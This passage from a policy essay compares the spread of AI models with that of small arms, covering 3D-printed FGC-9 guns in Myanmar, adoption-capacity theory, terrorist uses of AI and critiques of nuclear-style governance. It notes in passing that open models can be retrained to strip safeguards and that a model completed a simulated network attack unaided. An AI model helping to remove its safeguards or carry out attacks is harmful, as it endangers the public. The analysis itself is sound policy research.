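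In February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the group's challenge to New Jersey's law. The court held that the constitution's free-speech clause covers some computer code but not purely functional code, and that the group had not explained well enough which kind its files were. A better-argued case could still succeed. In August the group asked the Supreme Court to hear its appeal (Defense Distributed, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

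After 13 years of letters and lawsuits, the original publisher of the Liberator files has become more careful about its customers, but anyone willing to look elsewhere could get the files the whole time.

### Printed guns in Myanmar

*From Filament to Firepower* (Veillon, 2026) calls the Liberator brittle and considers it important mainly as proof that a gun could circulate as data. Volunteers improved on such designs, and in 2020 one of them released the FGC-9, a more capable gun intended for people who could not legally buy one.

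*Myanmar Rebels Rely on 3D Printed Guns to Fight Military Junta* reports that police identified the gun's designer, a 28-year-old in Germany, and raided his home in 2021. He died of a heart attack two days later, but his design continued to spread. When Moscow lost control of its licensees, it could still negotiate with their factories and governments, whereas after the designer's death nobody could have withdrawn the gun's design, even in theory.

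After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, the resistance groups that formed against it were desperately short of guns, and some 3D-printed guns called FGC-9s. Each cost less than $500, not counting the printer, according to *Anti-Junta Rebels Resort to 3D-Printed Weapons in Myanmar* (Primitivi, 2024). The rebels used them mainly to train recruits and to capture factory-made weapons in quick raids. They preferred factory-made guns for serious fighting and took printed ones on only a few combat operations.

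Veillon calls printing a revolution in how armed groups get weapons, but accepts that printed guns have displaced little conventional arms trafficking. Ammunition remains hard to make, though Veillon thinks it is becoming less of an obstacle. Armed groups also still rely on smugglers for other equipment. GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, reports that rebels in Myanmar printed their drone frames but had to smuggle in the batteries and motors from Thailand and China.

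The evidence so far suggests that printing guns helps a group most when it has almost none. Without the FGC-9, a 3D-printed gun, Myanmar's rebels would probably have relied on cruder home-made weapons and captured fewer good ones in the first year or two. They would not have waited decades for a similar gun, because hobbyists in several countries were working on similar designs.

Someone who publishes a design cannot choose who uses it, whereas a patron like the CIA at least began by choosing which rebels to arm. The designer of the FGC-9, a printed gun, said he wanted people to be able to resist governments, and rebels fighting a military regime did use it. But GNET (2026) cites a study of 35 incidents worldwide in which right-wing extremists were involved with printed firearms, and reports that researchers have found a dramatic increase in incidents involving printed guns since 2021.

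### Whether powerful actors still matter

The FGC-9 is hard to reconcile with the view that powerful actors decide how weapons spread. No government licensed it, sold it off or gave it to a client. A hobbyist and some online collaborators released the design once, and it spread because people could copy it for free. This was still a release decision, but any one person's decision matters much less if thousands of people could make the same one, since persuading one of them not to publish achieves little when another soon will.

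Leading AI models differ from rifles because the first copy costs so much to produce. A hobbyist can design a gun but cannot train a model like K3, so a rich company or a state has to train it before others can copy it. Few actors can afford to, and a government can find all of them.

Once a model's weights are released, minor actors matter as much as they do with printed guns. Meta offered LLaMA only to researchers, but an anonymous forum user leaked it to the public. Anyone with some skill can also retrain an open model to weaken its safeguards and publish the altered version, which everyone else can download without that skill. A developer that releases a powerful open model with good safeguards therefore relies on nobody ever doing this.

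The cost of producing the first copy of a model is also falling. Once an individual can afford to train a model that only a rich company can train today, that model will spread much more like the FGC-9.

### Having a weapon and being able to use it

An army or a rebel group can have a new weapon and get little out of it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains why in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an organisation has to change to use it well.

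Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and extensive reorganisation, so few navies have operated them effectively. Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive but require less reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet Horowitz found that older groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, tended not to adopt it, while many newer groups did. The older groups could have afforded it, so cost was not the only obstacle.

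The Kalashnikov requires little of either, which helps explain why it was useful to almost everyone who received one. Some organisations still resisted it, as several of Yugoslavia's generals did at first. The Stinger required more, because the Afghan rebels needed training to use it.

For AI, the theory predicts a large gap between having a model and benefiting from it. An organisation can ask a chatbot to translate a leaflet without reorganising, but using AI to run an intelligence service or a long hacking campaign requires people who can set goals, check results and act on them. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly argues that AI can improve terrorist groups' planning but cannot replace the trust, money and experience that complicated attacks require.

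This argument is stronger for physical attacks than for digital ones. In tests, K3 once completed a whole simulated network attack by itself. A model that can do this replaces some of the staff and coordination that a group needs under Horowitz's theory. It cannot replace them for a group that has to move people and explosives across a border.

### What terrorist groups have done with AI

Most of the available evidence suggests that terrorists use AI to do familiar things faster. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (CTC Sentinel, 2026), Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin find that AI clearly helps terrorists produce propaganda and probably helps them research targets. They find little evidence that it has given terrorists new kinds of attack or greatly improved their ability to carry out old ones.

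AI tools are cheap or free, but not everyone has access to them. In 2025 only 13 per cent of people in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, used the internet. More propaganda does not necessarily bring in more recruits, because everyone else can produce more material too and people can read only a limited amount. Jihadist groups may lose credibility if followers learn that AI wrote their religious messages.

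Glazzard and colleagues point out that earlier warnings often proved wrong. Politicians expected terrorists to carry out devastating cyberattacks, but nobody has confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation. Exaggerated fears can also do harm. The fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was a large part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003, and the invasion led to the looting of millions of ordinary guns.

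CSIS reaches much the same conclusion and expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups are usually cautious about new methods because a failed experiment can expose the whole group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade. But terrorist groups adopt tools that are already common. Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan reportedly began AI courses for its propagandists in 2023, and it later made news bulletins with artificial presenters.

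Some people also appear to have used AI to plan attacks. Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making a rocket. By July 2026, people had used AI as an assistant in more than 30 known plots or attacks worldwide. These cases don't show how many of the would-be attackers would have failed without it.

The terrorists' preference for cheap, simple and available tools is only partly reassuring, because a downloaded model with weakened safeguards can be all three. It is also private, since no provider sees the questions or can close the account. We may also learn little about individuals from the studies of organisations. Someone acting alone has no established methods to change and no colleagues to ask for advice, so even a modestly helpful model could make a larger difference. Broekaert and Clarke, who studied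 Islamic State's use of AI, find that it makes the more likely scenarios only moderately more severe, but warn that small gains in efficiency can add up.

### Objections to comparing AI with weapons

Some critics think the whole comparison with weapons is misleading. Their best-known target is the idea of an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, which Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have both proposed in some form. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against it on three grounds:

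- Nuclear technology has few uses, and the most important politically is the bomb. AI is useful in almost every field.
- A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which a small group of states can withhold. AI needs nothing that is equally easy to control. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, rivals will learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.
- A country either has a nuclear weapon or it does not, and even an old one transforms its position. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

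The last two are strong objections to the nuclear comparison but barely apply to the rifle comparison. Nobody can control the supply of steel, and an army with slightly better rifles has only a slight advantage. AI Frontiers itself lists machine guns among the technologies whose value is a matter of degree. On these points, small arms are therefore a better guide to AI than nuclear weapons. Portable missiles are closer to the nuclear case because few countries could make them.

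The most serious objection is the one about usefulness, and it applies to rifles too. But a rifle has few peaceful uses apart from hunting, sport and policing, so a government that stops a shipment to a war zone gives up very little. Most people who download a model want to write software, translate documents or do research. Some use it for defence, as Hugging Face did in July. Any account of who would have gone without an AI capability has to include these people too, because delaying a criminal by six months might also delay a hospital by six months.

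AI Frontiers adds that a country with more physics graduates can also build weapons more easily, yet nobody regulates physics degrees as weapons. The analogy works well for general scientific knowledge but is weaker for a model that can carry out an attack on its own, since a degree does not do the work for its holder. The article's remark that the danger from AI-supplied knowledge might be merely hypothetical was easier to defend in June 2025, when the article came out, than it is now, at least for hacking.

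A developer can also sometimes restrict a general-purpose model's dangerous abilities without withholding its other abilities. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, with limited success. The Centre for Future Generations similarly wants limits or staged releases only for high-risk models. It compares the spread of AI to that of 3D-printed guns but thinks AI could do far more damage.

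AI Frontiers favors technical standards and existing regulators, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets rules for air travel. Such bodies have considerable power over companies that need their approval. An airline that ignores safety rules can lose permission to land. A similar system could bind AI developers and the companies that host their models, but it would have little power over someone running a private copy.
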